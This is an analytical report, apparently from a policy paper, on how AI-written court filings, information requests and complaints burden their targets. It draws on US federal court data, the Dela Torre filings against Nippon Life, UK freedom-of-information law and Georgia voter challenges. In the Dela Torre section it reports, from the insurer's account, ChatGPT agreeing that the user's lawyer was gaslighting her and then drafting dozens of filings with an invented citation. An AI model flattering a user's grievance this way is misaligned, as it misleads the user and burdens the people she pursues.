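Most research on burdens concerns what states do to people who want something from them. Moynihan, in his newsletter, distinguishes these claimants from people who are the subject of the state's action, such as parents whose children social services take away. He notes that burdens accumulate for both groups. The catering partner is closer to the second group. If she gives up, she could lose money she already has, whereas a disability claimant who gives up goes without a benefit. The partner will probably hold out longer than a claimant and spend more doing so. So Deshpande and Li's 10 percent can't be used to estimate how many targets will stop answering.

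Other findings should carry over better, because they concern how people cope with demands rather than who makes them. Welfare claimants and abused women both lose time and miss opportunities because they must follow someone else's schedule, and some in both groups give up good claims. Stress seems likely to carry over too, and may be worse when the demands come from an opponent. Moynihan and colleagues argue that people resent a procedure more when it seems unfair or takes control away from them, and people have reason to feel both when someone is trying to exhaust them.

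The family-court findings on fear and trauma apply less well to other disputes, even those with a lot of paperwork. The women in Douglas's study knew what the man on the other side had already done to them, and a court date meant being in a room with him. Two former caterers with no history of violence would mostly lose time and money.

Hardly any of this research measures contacts made by AI, which is its largest gap. Schmitz and colleagues say that even their collection of 84 surges in demand for public services can't establish cause or measure AI's share. To learn what happens to the recipients, researchers would have to follow people in comparable lawsuits, some with opponents who use AI and some without, and record the hours they spend, the deadlines they miss and the claims they drop. This would be hard because the opponents who choose AI may differ in other ways from those who don't,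 and many won't admit to using it.

Without such a study, it isn't clear whether an AI-written filing hurts its recipient more or less than one written by a person. A courteous motion may frighten a woman less than an angry one, but she may find it harder to persuade others that something is wrong. Miller and Smolter warn that outsiders easily overlook paper abuse because the man is exercising legal rights, and well-written papers would make it look even more legitimate.

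### Whose burden counts

A complaint about repeated requests may be about a nuisance or about a poor person with a good claim. A landlord who won't fix the heating may describe a tenant's tenth letter as harassment, and an office that keeps losing a form may say the same of the person who keeps sending it. Doctors once diagnosed obsessive complainants with "querulous paranoia", but the diagnosis fell out of use, largely because people had misused it to stigmatise those with valid grievances.

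Research on burdens also gives reason to be suspicious when institutions complain of overload. Moynihan and colleagues argue that politicians use burdens to change policy without open debate, since a new form or check can pass as a technical fix. They trace how the difficulty of getting Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, changed in Wisconsin under three governors, in line with each one's political philosophy. An agency that wanted fewer claims could now present a new fee or identity check as protection against AI.

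Abused women have particular reason to worry about stricter rules, because a court that judged people by how much they file could end up restricting the victim. Douglas points out that many abused women need to go back to court often, to change the conditions of an order when the man changes his behaviour or to enforce arrangements for the children. *Incredible Women* describes a similar concern that abusers will use new criminal laws against coercive control, meaning a pattern of dominating a partner's life, to have the victim prosecuted.

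The same research explains both harms. The disabled person who gives up on a crowded office and the woman who withdraws her application for protection both faced a procedure that was more than they could bear, though in her case a private opponent used it on purpose. Concern for one doesn't rule out concern for the other, and anyone who proposes a safeguard for targets should count the burden on honest claimants in the same way. A blanket fee does badly by that test, because the office closings suggest it would drive away some people with good claims.

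This reply doesn't settle cases where the two burdens conflict, as when a target can be spared a motion only by making it harder for a sincere opponent to file one. Douglas would have judges look at the history between the two people, including their filings in other courts, before deciding whether an application is an exercise of rights or part of the abuse. That would protect a woman who files often for good reason. But judges would have to read a lot of background material early in the case, and they have less time for that when filings get longer.

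## AI-written court filings against one opponent

The burden a court filing puts on its target depends on the stage of the lawsuit. A judge may dispose of the filing before the target has to respond, or the target may lose the whole case by ignoring it. US federal courts are a good place to study this because they share the same basic rules and most of the data on AI-written filings come from them.

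### From draft to ruling

Suppose the former caterer has moved to another state and claims $80,000 for the equipment. He can then sue in federal court, which hears cases under federal law and disputes over more than $75,000 between people from different states. His AI agent drafts a complaint that gives the court's basis for hearing the case, his legal theory and the supporting facts. Because he has no lawyer, the judge will read it charitably and often overlook technical defects, a practice that Shah and Levy trace to a 1972 Supreme Court decision.

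The plaintiff pays the filing fee, or asks the court to waive it by declaring under penalty of perjury that he can't afford it. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that 35.9 percent of self-represented plaintiffs had waivers after the release of ChatGPT, down from 42.3 percent before. A waiver also gives the defendant some protection, because the judge must dismiss a frivolous case brought under one, and many judges check for this before the defendant receives anything.

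The clerk then enters the complaint on the docket, the running list of everything filed in the case. Like the recorders who had to accept false liens, clerks may not refuse a paper merely because its form is wrong. Someone other than the plaintiff then serves the complaint by delivering it to the defendant with a summons.

Ignoring an opponent is most dangerous in court. A defendant in federal court generally has 21 days to respond to a complaint, and if she does nothing, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment and win without a trial. She can represent herself, but a company must appear through a lawyer. If she hires a lawyer, she pays for either a point-by-point answer to the complaint or a motion to dismiss, which argues that the case should end even if everything alleged is true.

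If a plaintiff amends a complaint, the defendant has to respond again, often within two weeks. James Tyminski, a defence lawyer quoted in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, described a self-represented plaintiff who filed five or six "very lengthy" amended complaints. He thinks AI helped write them. The court struck out most of them and then dismissed the case. Tyminski believes the plaintiff would have recovered something if she had had a lawyer.

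Later motions need neither a fee nor a summons. The court's electronic system sends each one to the target's lawyer, and local rules or the judge set a deadline for responding, often two or three weeks. A target who misses the deadline seldom loses the case, but the judge may treat the motion as unopposed and grant it. Her lawyer must therefore read every motion and answer any that might succeed. A judge can spare her the expense by denying a hopeless motion before her response is due. Neither Shah and Levy nor Cohen-Sasson measured how often judges do this, which largely determines p, the share of filings that the target must answer.

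Demands for information usually reach her without going through the judge. Each side can send the other written questions, requests for documents and requests to admit particular facts. If she doesn't answer a request to admit a fact within 30 days, the court treats the fact as admitted. Most of these exchanges never appear on the docket, so a count of docket entries misses some of the most expensive work.

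After a judge rules on one motion, the person who filed it can ask the judge to reconsider, file a motion about something else, or appeal. Even after a case closes, a party can ask the judge to reopen it on grounds such as fraud or new evidence.

Defence lawyers differ on how much AI adds to the bill. In *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026), Kristin White of the employment law firm Fisher Phillips said that self-represented cases can cost 10 to 15 percent more than a typical employment claim. The litigants demand larger settlements, file many motions and fight harder over information. Minh Vu of Seyfarth Shaw, who defends companies against disability-access claims, called her cases far more expensive than usual and said that replies to her filings arrived within an hour. Both lawyers earn their living from defending such cases, yet White's figure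 is modest. If AI-assisted opponents commonly filed as many motions as AI now makes possible, defence bills would have risen by much more than 15 percent.

AI may also make each document more expensive to answer. Complaints that Cohen-Sasson flagged as probably AI-drafted had a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words, versus 4.40 in comparable unflagged complaints. The opposing lawyer has to look up each citation, including those to cases that don't exist.

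### The Dela Torre filings

The most widely discussed dispute of this kind began as an ordinary disability claim. Most of what the public knows about it comes from Nippon Life (2026), the insurer targeted by the filings, which gave its account in a lawsuit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The lawsuit was still pending in October 2026.

Graciela Dela Torre had disability cover through her employer. In 2019 the insurer accepted her claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. It stopped paying in November 2021 after deciding she was no longer disabled, and she sued a year later. They settled in January 2024. She received a payment, gave up all claims connected with the policy, and agreed to a dismissal "with prejudice", meaning she could not sue over the same matter again.

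A year later she wrote to her lawyer that she thought the settlement rested on errors and missing documents. He replied that she had signed a release and nobody could reopen the case. According to the insurer, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and it answered that he was. She dismissed her lawyers. On January 22, 2025, she filed her own motion to reopen the case, arguing that her lawyer had pressured her into signing a blank signature page and that she had learned some of the terms too late.

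Thirty more filings followed in that case. One was a subpoena demanding surveillance records and privileged legal communications within five days, although the case had closed a year earlier. On February 13 the judge refused to reopen the case, writing that Dela Torre's "second thoughts" about the settlement were not a valid reason.

The day before that ruling, she had filed a second lawsuit against two other companies, with allegations including fraud and interference with her Social Security disability benefits. In March she added the insurer as a defendant. She later asked the court to make one of the insurer's lawyers prove that he was too injured to work, after the judge had already given him more time. She also accused him of forgery.

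Published totals for her filings differ because they cover different parts of the record. The figure of 44 comes from the insurer's list of motions, memoranda, demands, petitions and requests in the second lawsuit. The insurer separately lists 14 requests for judicial notice, which ask a judge to accept a fact without proof. The two lists add up to 58, or "about 60", but one document is on both, so the true number is 57. The first lawsuit adds 31, counting the motion to reopen, for a total of about 88 filings in the two cases, besides the complaints in the second one.

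*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) and *AI Assisted Pro Se Litigation* (Product Law Perspective, 2026) both give totals of around 60 filings for the two lawsuits combined, which is too low. Product Law Perspective, a law firm blog, also reports that the 58 filings arrived within about three weeks, but they were spread over nearly a year.

Even at the slower pace, the second lawsuit's docket grew much faster than average. It had reached entry 137 by the 168th day, according to the numbers and dates the insurer cites. Self-represented cases in mid-2025 averaged 23.3 entries in 180 days. Both counts include filings by the other parties and the judge.

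The insurer puts its costs, legal expenses and fees at about $300,000, or roughly $3,400 for each of the 88 filings. That is more than seven times the average assumed for the catering partner. But the insurer has not published a breakdown, and the total covers its whole effort to defend the settlement, perhaps including an arbitration it started. It also has a reason to put the figure high, because it is claiming the money from OpenAI along with $10 million in punitive damages. Some of the filings can't have cost it much. In April 2025, for example, Dela Torre asked the judge to take notice of alleged sanctions against the insurer, and the judge refused only two docket entries later.

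The evidence that ChatGPT wrote the filings is good but circumstantial. The insurer points to phrasing and layout typical of the chatbot, including a scales-of-justice symbol in the headings. It also found a citation to *Carr v. Gateway*, a 2013 decision that does not exist but that ChatGPT described when asked. Bayles (2026), in *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use*, found that this was a garbled reference to a consumer case of the same name, which the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 2011. Dela Torre did not respond to Bayles's questions, but in a court filing she had described ChatGPT as "a tool specifically designed to help individuals like me". OpenAI told Bayles that the complaint has no merit.

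The insurer also argues that she could not have kept up this volume without ChatGPT, because she has no legal training and says she has trouble with her hands. This is plausible, though relying on her hand trouble seems inconsistent with the insurer's decision that she was no longer disabled.

Her motive is harder to judge. The insurer calls the campaign revenge, and her motion demanding an injured lawyer's medical proof does look vindictive. But in that motion she also complained that the court had shown his injuries more respect than hers, which suggests she believed in her grievance. The judge who refused to reopen the first case attributed her request to regret. The lawyer she accused of forgery is one of the lawyers bringing the suit against OpenAI, so he is not a neutral witness to her state of mind.

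Dela Torre may well have started as a sincere litigant who could not stop. Angela Tripp of the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, told Bayles that legal aid lawyers spend all day telling people they can't do what they want. Dela Torre's lawyer had told her the same thing. If the insurer's account is right, she then found an AI that agreed with her and could draft her next motion.

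### The rise in self-represented cases

One dispute can't show how common such campaigns are. Shah and Levy studied more than 4.5 million non-prisoner federal civil cases filed since fiscal year 2005. Self-represented cases made up about 11 percent of filings until 2022 and 16.8 percent in fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Pro Se and Non-Pro Se Filings, by District* gives almost the same share, with 41,788 of 249,782 cases. The rise has probably continued, as eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports 29,323 self-represented suits in 2026 as of May.

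Almost all of the growth came from plaintiffs. Cases with a self-represented plaintiff rose from an average of 19,705 a year before AI to 39,167 in fiscal 2025, while those with a self-represented defendant fell slightly. The growth was concentrated in types of cases that people already often brought without lawyers, such as civil rights and foreclosure cases. Patent and product liability cases hardly changed.

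Shah and Levy report that by the second quarter of 2025, total docket entries per court from the first 180 days of self-represented cases were 158 percent above their level before AI. Entries per case rose by 38 percent, so the rest of the increase must come from nearly twice as many cases. Only the rise in entries per case could reflect people filing more against an opponent they had already sued, and some of those added entries are the opponent's or the judge's.

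To check that AI was involved, Shah and Levy ran Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, on 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year since 2019. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023 and 36 of the 200 from early 2026, or 18 percent, with a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. The sample includes complaints written by lawyers, whose cases are overrepresented in the archive it came from. If people without lawyers use AI more, as seems likely, the share among their complaints is higher than 18 percent.

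The new cases seem to end much as the old ones did, and about as quickly. Among cases finished within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60 percent before AI and 63 percent after. Settlements rose from about 20 to 23 percent, and self-represented litigants still win less than 1 percent. The rise in settlements could mean that more people with small but valid claims are getting paid, or that more defendants are paying to end weak cases. The court's outcome codes don't distinguish between the two.

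Cohen-Sasson used different methods on much the same data and reached a similar overall result. The share of cases brought by self-represented plaintiffs rose from 11.33 percent before ChatGPT to 16.94 percent after it. He then scored the text of 12,842 complaints in two large categories, civil rights and "other statutory" cases. The scores measured how uniform the sentence lengths were, how varied the vocabulary was, and how often the complaint used words typical of AI writing, and he did not use a commercial detector. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored highly, so he counted only the increase in the share with high scores. That increase was 13.9 percentage points among complaints not written on a court's standard form.

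Among the free-form complaints in cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1 percent of the ones he flagged and 53.6 percent of the others. This doesn't contradict Shah and Levy, because if about one complaint in seven is AI-drafted and those are dismissed 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate rises by only about one point. The flagged complaints were also less likely to win, but that comparison rests on about three wins in 47 cases and is very weak evidence.

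Flagged cases more often ended before the defendant had filed an answer, 47.8 percent of the time compared with 39.0 percent. These early endings may not have saved defendants much. Judges dismissed some of the cases unprompted, but in others the defendant had probably paid a lawyer to write a motion to dismiss, which usually comes before any answer.

### How much of this is AI

Georgetown Law disputes that AI explains the rise in its response to Shah and Levy. Filings by people with and without lawyers both began growing in 2021, after a dip during the pandemic and well before ChatGPT. Household debt was climbing, and people who fall behind on their bills get sued and can't afford lawyers. In 2025 the federal government also cut back its consumer-protection and civil rights enforcement, which left more people to sue for themselves.

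The rise in self-representation began before AI drafting was common, so something else probably accounts for the early part. In Cohen-Sasson's data, the self-represented share averaged 13.06 percent in the last four quarters before ChatGPT, already above the long-run 11.33 percent. Shah and Levy counted 27,370 self-represented cases in fiscal 2023, 18 percent more than the earlier average, when their AI detector flagged only 1 percent of complaints. Other causes explain the later part less well, because Cohen-Sasson's trend rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year before ChatGPT and by about three points a year afterwards.

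Economic distress does not explain the details well. If creditors' lawsuits were bringing people to court, the number of self-represented defendants should have risen, but it fell. Fee waivers should have become more common but became rarer, though many people in financial trouble earn too much to qualify. Sources also disagree about how much an earlier downturn increased self-represented filings. Georgetown Law says they rose 42 percent between 2008 and 2012. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts, citing official data to Law360 Pulse, makes the same argument with a rise of nearly 13 percent between 2007 and 2013.

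The retreat of federal enforcement is harder to dismiss because it would increase the kinds of cases that grew most. But the self-represented share had already reached 14.5 percent in the fiscal year ending in September 2024, before that retreat began.

Georgetown Law also distrusts AI detectors, noting that the benchmark behind Pangram did not include legal text and that researchers have found detectors wrongly flagging work by non-native English speakers. The single flag among 800 older complaints largely answers these objections, because those complaints were legal text and some of their writers presumably were not native speakers. Detectors can also miss lightly edited AI text, but that would make the true figure higher. Georgetown Law wrongly describes the 1,600 sampled documents as filings by self-represented people, and so presents the 18 percent as their rate of AI use.

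Everyone gained access to chatbots at the same time, so Shah and Levy had no group without AI to compare with, and they write that they "do not claim to identify a causal effect". Cohen-Sasson also calls his design descriptive. Yet Shah and Levy's conclusion refers to a "technology-driven" increase, and both they and Cohen-Sasson have made stronger claims to reporters. Tashea told Law360 Pulse that nobody has shown whether AI is leading to lawsuits that otherwise would not exist. AI probably caused much of the increase after 2023, given the timing and the kinds of case involved, but these data don't show how much.

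Georgetown Law's last complaint is that Shah and Levy blame self-represented litigants by calling their cases a burden on courts, when these people are using the only help they can afford. It points out that companies use AI too, particularly for bulk debt collection, where the targets are often poor. Shah and Levy's data don't capture this use of AI because they cover federal courts, and most debt collection suits go to state courts.

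### One sender, one target

Even a complete answer about causation would not show whether the filings were harassment. Shah and Levy and Cohen-Sasson counted cases, docket entries and writing styles. A dismissed case may have been hopeless without being malicious, and a long docket may come from a complicated dispute.

The best available evidence about who is filing counts against harassment as an explanation for the surge. Among free-form complaints filed after ChatGPT, 79.4 percent of those Cohen-Sasson flagged came from people whose names had not appeared in his sample before, compared with 70.2 percent of the rest. If serial litigants were behind the surge, the flagged complaints would be expected to have the lower share of new names. Shah and Levy's rough check of plaintiffs' last names found that existing filers were bringing somewhat more cases, but newcomers accounted for far more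 of the growth.

Some newcomers have a case to argue. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager, told Law360 Pulse that he had approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations before suing four universities for racial discrimination after they rejected his son. None would take the cases. He and his son used AI to draft the complaints, and one complaint has partly survived a motion to dismiss.

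However, a first-time filer can still wear down an opponent. Cohen-Sasson's method would probably count Dela Torre as a newcomer if her second complaint were in his sample, because lawyers represented her in the earlier case and it concerned employee benefits, a category he left out. Her 57 filings in the second lawsuit all came after the complaint, so neither his text analysis nor the Pangram test would have detected them.

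A better test would count the lawsuits between each pair of plaintiff and defendant, and the motions filed in each suit, before and after 2022. Harassment would show up among the most extreme pairs, which averages hide. Neither Cohen-Sasson nor Shah and Levy report such a count. Cohen-Sasson tracked plaintiffs' names but not defendants' names. Shah and Levy had only last names and are now matching their records to more complete ones.

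Counting filings by target alone would mislead, because different people with separate requests may be filing against the same defendant. In Vermont, self-represented filings rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in fiscal 2024, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*. Nearly all the growth came from petitions by many separate people asking judges to order the US immigration agency to act.

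Matching pairs of names can also mislead when several people work together. Strom describes a man who has been suing ICANN, which oversees internet domain names, and the registry company Verisign. He claims that since at least 2008 they have wrongly denied him single-character addresses such as "a.com". The judge found that he had filed duplicate motions and kept citing invented cases after apologising for them. The defendants' lawyers asked for more than $210,000 for the time they had spent on this, and the judge awarded a little over $66,000. The man said he was training five other people to use AI to sue the same organisations, and the judge noted that at least two new plaintiffs had since sued Verisign. A researcher matching names would treat those two plaintiffs as unconnected to him and to each other.

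Federal data would also miss most fights between former spouses, including most of those in which women's former partners kept taking them back to court, because family cases usually go to state courts. State and local courts handle more than 90 percent of American civil litigation, according to Shah and Levy, and have lower fees and simpler rules. Shah and Levy have only begun to collect the state records.

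## Information requests and complaints to public bodies

A sender can make someone answer without filing a lawsuit. In the UK, anyone can ask a public body for records it holds, usually without paying or giving a reason, and the body has 20 working days to reply. Even to refuse a request, an official has to write a notice stating the legal ground. The requester can then ask for an internal review, complain to the regulator and appeal to a tribunal. One person sent 32 requests to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. The service refused them all and carried out three internal reviews, the first dated September 2022. According to a tribunal ruling on Open Court Data, the dispute was still going on in 2026.

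The public body was the target in that dispute, but a sender can also use a public body to target someone else. He can send a medical regulator a complaint about a doctor, or an election office a challenge to a neighbour's right to vote, and the law obliges that body to look into it. If it can't dismiss the matter straight away, the doctor or neighbour has to defend themselves. The false reports of child abuse that Miller and Smolter counted as paper abuse work the same way.

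A complaint is as easy to send as a motion, but the burden on others now has two parts. The office has to read every complaint, and the accused person has to answer the ones the office takes up. So p, the share of items the accused must answer, depends mostly on how well the office screens out bad complaints before it contacts anybody.

### Surges in 84 public services

The broadest evidence on overloaded public bodies is Schmitz and colleagues' dataset on agentic flooding, which covers 13 kinds of service, such as benefits, tax and freedom of information, in 12 countries. For each service type in each country, they used a language model with web search to list services where AI use might be driving up demand. This produced 2,288 candidates, of which a researcher removed 78. They then used one model to gather evidence on each remaining service and another to critique the result, and the researcher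 decided what to keep.

The dataset covers 84 services in 11 countries. A service qualified only if there was a specific way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and a public statement from an official or a reputable outside source linking the change to AI. The last requirement excluded the most candidates.

Officials pointed to AI in 58 of the 84 cases (69 percent), while only outside sources did so in the other 26. In 87 percent of cases, the cause was AI's ability to write legally sophisticated text cheaply. Courts and legal services made up the largest group, with 19 cases, followed by complaints to regulators, with 10.

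Schmitz and colleagues recorded longer or more complex requests in 76 of the services and more requests in 50. Both changes occurred in 42 services, which leaves 34 where requests became harder but not more numerous. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, received submissions of more than 4,000 pages. In the catering example's terms, AI has raised r, the cost of each answer, more often than n, the number of filings.

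The cases of bad faith include a few organised campaigns and Brazilians who claimed disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. The researchers did not code how many requests each sender made, so ten thousand extra requests from ten people would look the same in the dataset as ten thousand from ten thousand people. The dataset therefore can't show how common persistence by one sender is.

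Planning objections probably give a sender less leverage than information requests do. The dataset includes British consultations on local development plans, German ones on the environmental effects of projects, and Japanese ones on energy strategy. Officials generally have to consider consultation responses, but they don't have to answer each one. In the German and Japanese cases, the authorities dismissed responses in batches. A thousand copies of one objection may therefore take an office little more work than a single copy, though someone still has to read a long objection that raises a new point.

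The 84 cases out of 2,288 candidates (3.7 percent) don't show how common AI flooding is across public services. The model picked candidates that looked vulnerable, and an office may be struggling with AI-written requests without having said so in public. Schmitz and colleagues make no claim about how common flooding is or how much of it AI caused. They have yearly figures for only 25 of the cases, and some of those surges began before ChatGPT existed.

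They argue that any other explanation would require many officials in different countries and services to have independently made the same mistake. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because officials everywhere read the same news about AI. An office that has missed its targets also has a reason to blame an outside cause.

### Complaints about a named professional

Two British regulators reported almost identical rises in complaints but explained them differently. The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers in England and Wales, had about 25 percent more complaints a year and called AI a contributing factor. A spokesperson quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Bar Standards Board sees influx of AI-generated complaints against barristers* (2026) said that AI-written reports can take longer to assess. Complaints to the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors, also rose 25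 percent in 2025, the largest rise in 20 years. In *Concerns about fitness to practise* (2026), the GMC suggests causes such as pressure on health services and greater awareness of how to complain, and does not mention AI. Under Schmitz and colleagues' rules, the Bar Standards Board's statement would qualify its service for the dataset, but the GMC's would not.

The barristers' regulator may well be right, since its staff read the reports, but it was less sure earlier. When reports had risen 24 percent, its then director general, Mark Neale, said he had found no single cause and wondered about "general disenchantment", according to Legal Futures' *Reports to BSB about barrister conduct jump by 24%*. The regulator also had delays to explain, since its *Business Plan* shows that by July 2025 it had promised the body that oversees it to improve its performance. In June 2026 the law firm Kingsley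 Napley (2026) still described regulators' evidence on AI and complaint numbers as anecdotal.

AI can also raise the number of complaints by referring people to a complaints body, even if it doesn't write the complaints. The European Ombudsman (2026), which investigates how EU institutions treat people, received 3,490 complaints in 2025, up from 2,264 in 2024. The office thinks part of the rise came from AI tools suggesting it to people looking for help. The number of inquiries it handled rose much less, by 19 percent.

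The GMC's figures show how much an early check can protect the people complained about. The law requires the GMC to consider every concern, but it contacts the doctor only if it opens a preliminary enquiry or a full investigation. In 2024 it assessed 10,769 concerns and opened an enquiry or investigation in 1,390 of them, or 13 percent. In 2025 it did so in 1,495 out of 13,465, or 11 percent. The number of concerns rose by 25 percent, while the number of cases in which a doctor had to be told rose by only about 8 percent. GMC staff still had to read all the extra concerns.

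The protection is incomplete. The GMC opened 554 preliminary enquiries in 2025 and closed 467 of them without a full investigation, but by then the doctors and their employers knew about the enquiries. It also referred 291 other concerns to employers. The GMC counts concerns rather than complainants, so its figures don't show whether a few people are complaining repeatedly about the same doctor.

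A patient can also avoid this check by writing to the clinic. Pallavi Bradshaw of the Medical Protection Society, which helps doctors deal with complaints and claims, says its members are seeing a surge in AI-generated letters. The letters can be seven pages or longer and often include questionable legal arguments, as CodeBlue's *Medics Seeing Surge In AI-Generated Complaints, Says Indemnity Body* (2026) reports from a conference in Malaysia. British hospital trusts have received letters that contain invented information and can run to dozens of pages, according to HSJ's *Trusts see surge in AI-generated complaints*. In a small clinic, the doctor may have to answer these letters personally. Neither report suggests that the patients are malicious, and a patient with a real injury could easily send a letter like this.

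Overload can also hurt the accused person. If a regulator takes longer to clear its backlog, a barrister facing a baseless report waits longer to hear that it has been dismissed.

### Challenges to voters

The best-documented case of a few people using a public body's duties against many others comes from the US state of Georgia, though it involved spreadsheets rather than chatbots. Most American states let residents challenge other people's registration to vote. A 2021 Georgia law made explicit that anyone could challenge an unlimited number of voters in their own county. In the 30 counties that ProPublica examined, six activists had filed about 89,000 of the 100,000 challenges made since then.

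A former finance executive in Forsyth County began challenging voter registrations in March 2022, when he emailed a list of 13 people registered at post office boxes. His next batch named 507 voters, and by October he was sending nearly 15,800 at a time. The county board threw out about 28,500 of his challenges at once because they relied on matching the voter roll against change-of-address records, a method a federal court had disallowed.

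The small first batch did more harm to some voters than the large ones, because the board considered its challenges individually and upheld five. Joseph Riggs, one of the voters removed, was living in a tent and working three part-time jobs. He thought going to the hearing would mean an expensive taxi ride and unpaid time off, and he did not remember seeing in the letter that he could send paperwork instead. He didn't contest the challenge, and he then believed he had no valid address to register with again.

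Other voters kept their registration but had to defend it. Chris Ramsey, a teacher whose cancer treatment had weakened his immune system, drove to a crowded hearing in Atlanta, paid $20 for parking and waited nearly two hours to speak. The challenge concerned a clerical error in his address that he had already tried to correct. At the same hearing, a survivor of domestic violence explained that she used a post office box to keep her address private.

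The man who challenged Ramsey and almost 10,000 others called himself "free labor" for the election system. He blamed officials for not making clear that voters could respond without attending. Some challenges identified errors in the rolls, though officials said routine maintenance would have caught many of these. About 11,100 of the 100,000 challenges succeeded, and most of those marked the voter as "challenged" rather than removing them.

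The tactic has spread since then. The Brennan Center, a left-leaning law and policy institute, counted at least 185,232 challenges in 2024 and found that officials had clearly accepted about 3 percent. The count is incomplete because some offices kept poor records or refused to share them, according to Colorado Newsline's *Brennan Center report predicts mass voter challenges likely in midterm elections* (2026). Even a hopeless challenge can require officials to act. In some states they automatically contact the voter, and in some they then hold a hearing, according to the Brennan Center.

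Schmitz and colleagues list American voter challenges among their cases of AI-related flooding. The campaigns described here show what persistence can do when it takes little effort, but they are weak evidence about AI, because ordinary software was enough to match the records and fill in the forms. AI could still make such campaigns harder for officials to handle. The Forsyth board could dismiss 28,500 challenges at once because they shared one flaw. If each had come with its own plausible evidence, the board would have had far more to read.

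### When a UK public body may refuse

The UK's Freedom of Information Act lets public bodies refuse vexatious requests under section 14 but doesn't define "vexatious". In the leading case, a Mr Dransfield had sent a public authority a series of requests about lightning protection. The Upper Tribunal, an appeal court for disputes with public bodies, ruled that a request is vexatious if it is a "manifestly unjustified, inappropriate or improper use" of the Act. The judge suggested considering four themes, but not as a checklist: the burden on the body and its staff, the requester's motive, the value or serious purpose of the request, and any harassment or distress to staff. *Vexatious and manifestly unreasonable requests*, a post on the legal blog Panopticon, sets out the decision.

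Burden depends on the number of requests, how frequent they are, how long they have gone on, how much they ask for and the size of the body. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the Act, gives two contrasting examples in *How do we consider burden, motive and harassment?* A parish council, the smallest unit of English local government, said that one man had sent it 215 emails about the ownership of some land. A tribunal accepted that the five hours a month spent dealing with them were a significant burden because the council had one part-time clerk and a few volunteers. The Cabinet Office, a central government department, argued unsuccessfully that it had too few officers with the right experience.

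Motive is normally irrelevant to an information request, but it counts in deciding whether the request is vexatious. A requester may begin with a fair question and slide into asking how officials treated him, which the Upper Tribunal called "vexatiousness by drift". One man spent 15 months disputing the authenticity of a painting that the state had accepted in place of inheritance tax, then asked Arts Council England for all the information his own emails had generated. A tribunal saw little public interest in that request. The ICO adds that a change of subject can be innocent, since journalists often use one answer to work out what to ask for next.

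A request can have real value and still be vexatious. In Dransfield's case, a Court of Appeal judge wrote that vexatiousness "primarily involves making a request which has no reasonable foundation". Public bodies worried that they could no longer refuse any request with some public interest. In 2016 the Upper Tribunal held that the appeal had not changed the tribunal's earlier test, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Dransfield revisited*.

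Harassment doesn't have to be deliberate. In the parish council case, the tribunal found that the man had not intended to harass anyone, but that the volume of his correspondence could still leave the clerk and councillors feeling harassed. A refusal is easier to justify when the requester accuses staff of crimes without evidence or aims requests at one employee out of a grudge.

The test for vexatious requests can apply to fluent, polite AI-written requests because it depends so heavily on history. The Court of Appeal found nothing vexatious in Dransfield's request itself, which it called precise and politely worded, Local Government Lawyer reports. He lost because of his past dealings with the authority. Using a chatbot to moderate their tone therefore gives requesters little protection.

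The test also protects requesters. The Upper Tribunal warned public bodies against using section 14 to block genuine attempts to hold them to account. Section 14 applies to the request rather than the person, so a refusal doesn't bar someone from asking about other things. A body that handled earlier requests badly has a weaker case for refusing the next one. In *Peter Stead v The Information Commissioner*, the First-tier Tribunal found that the University of York was not entitled to treat a request as vexatious and had to respond again.

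In May 2026 the ICO applied these rules to AI in its guidance *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*. A request isn't invalid just because it was written with AI, even if it cites cases that don't exist. Officials may politely tell the requester that the AI got something wrong, ask what he wants, or help him narrow a request that would cost too much to answer. The ICO thinks AI may explain why many public bodies received more requests in 2025. It said in its announcement that the guidance does not change the law.

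The ICO gives five situations in which a body may consider refusing a request. A request may be excessively burdensome even though it falls within the separate cost limit. A requester may be using AI to ask repeatedly for much the same information, to pursue a matter the body has said is closed, or just to cause disruption. Or a group may be using AI to send many related requests as part of a campaign. Only the campaign example presents a new difficulty. Officials could once infer coordination from similar wording, but people who have never met may now send similar letters because they used the same chatbot.

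Private companies face a related problem when people request copies of their own personal data. In *AI-generated DSARs*, the law firm Slaughter and May expects the ICO to take a similar view of these requests.

### One request to a parish council

Suppose a parish council employs a clerk for 12 hours a week. A resident suspects that she let a friend jump the waiting list for allotments, the small garden plots the council rents out. In his first three requests, he asks for the allocation rules, the minutes of a meeting and the list with the names removed. She answers them all on time, and an outside investigator later finds that she broke no rules. The resident's AI agent then sends ten more requests, mostly about how she handled the earlier ones.

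A man's fourteenth information request reaches the council in the tenth week. It is courteous, runs to three pages and cites a tribunal decision that doesn't exist. He asks for every message the council has sent or received about his previous requests, along with the clerk's timesheets.

The clerk could probably refuse the request for her timesheets. If each earlier request took three hours, she has spent 39 of her 120 paid hours on them, about a third, which is a heavy burden for a council of this size. The requests have shifted from the allotments to her, and her timesheets have little to do with who got a plot. The requester's original question had a serious purpose, but the investigator has answered it. Asking for the timesheets also singles out one employee, which would be distressing however politely he does it.

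None of this depends on the use of AI, and the false citation alone would not justify a refusal. If the same three pages were the resident's first request, the clerk would have to deal with it normally, perhaps by asking him to narrow it. If she had ignored his first three requests, many of the next ten would look like a result of her own failure. A large city council could hardly call 39 hours a heavy burden.

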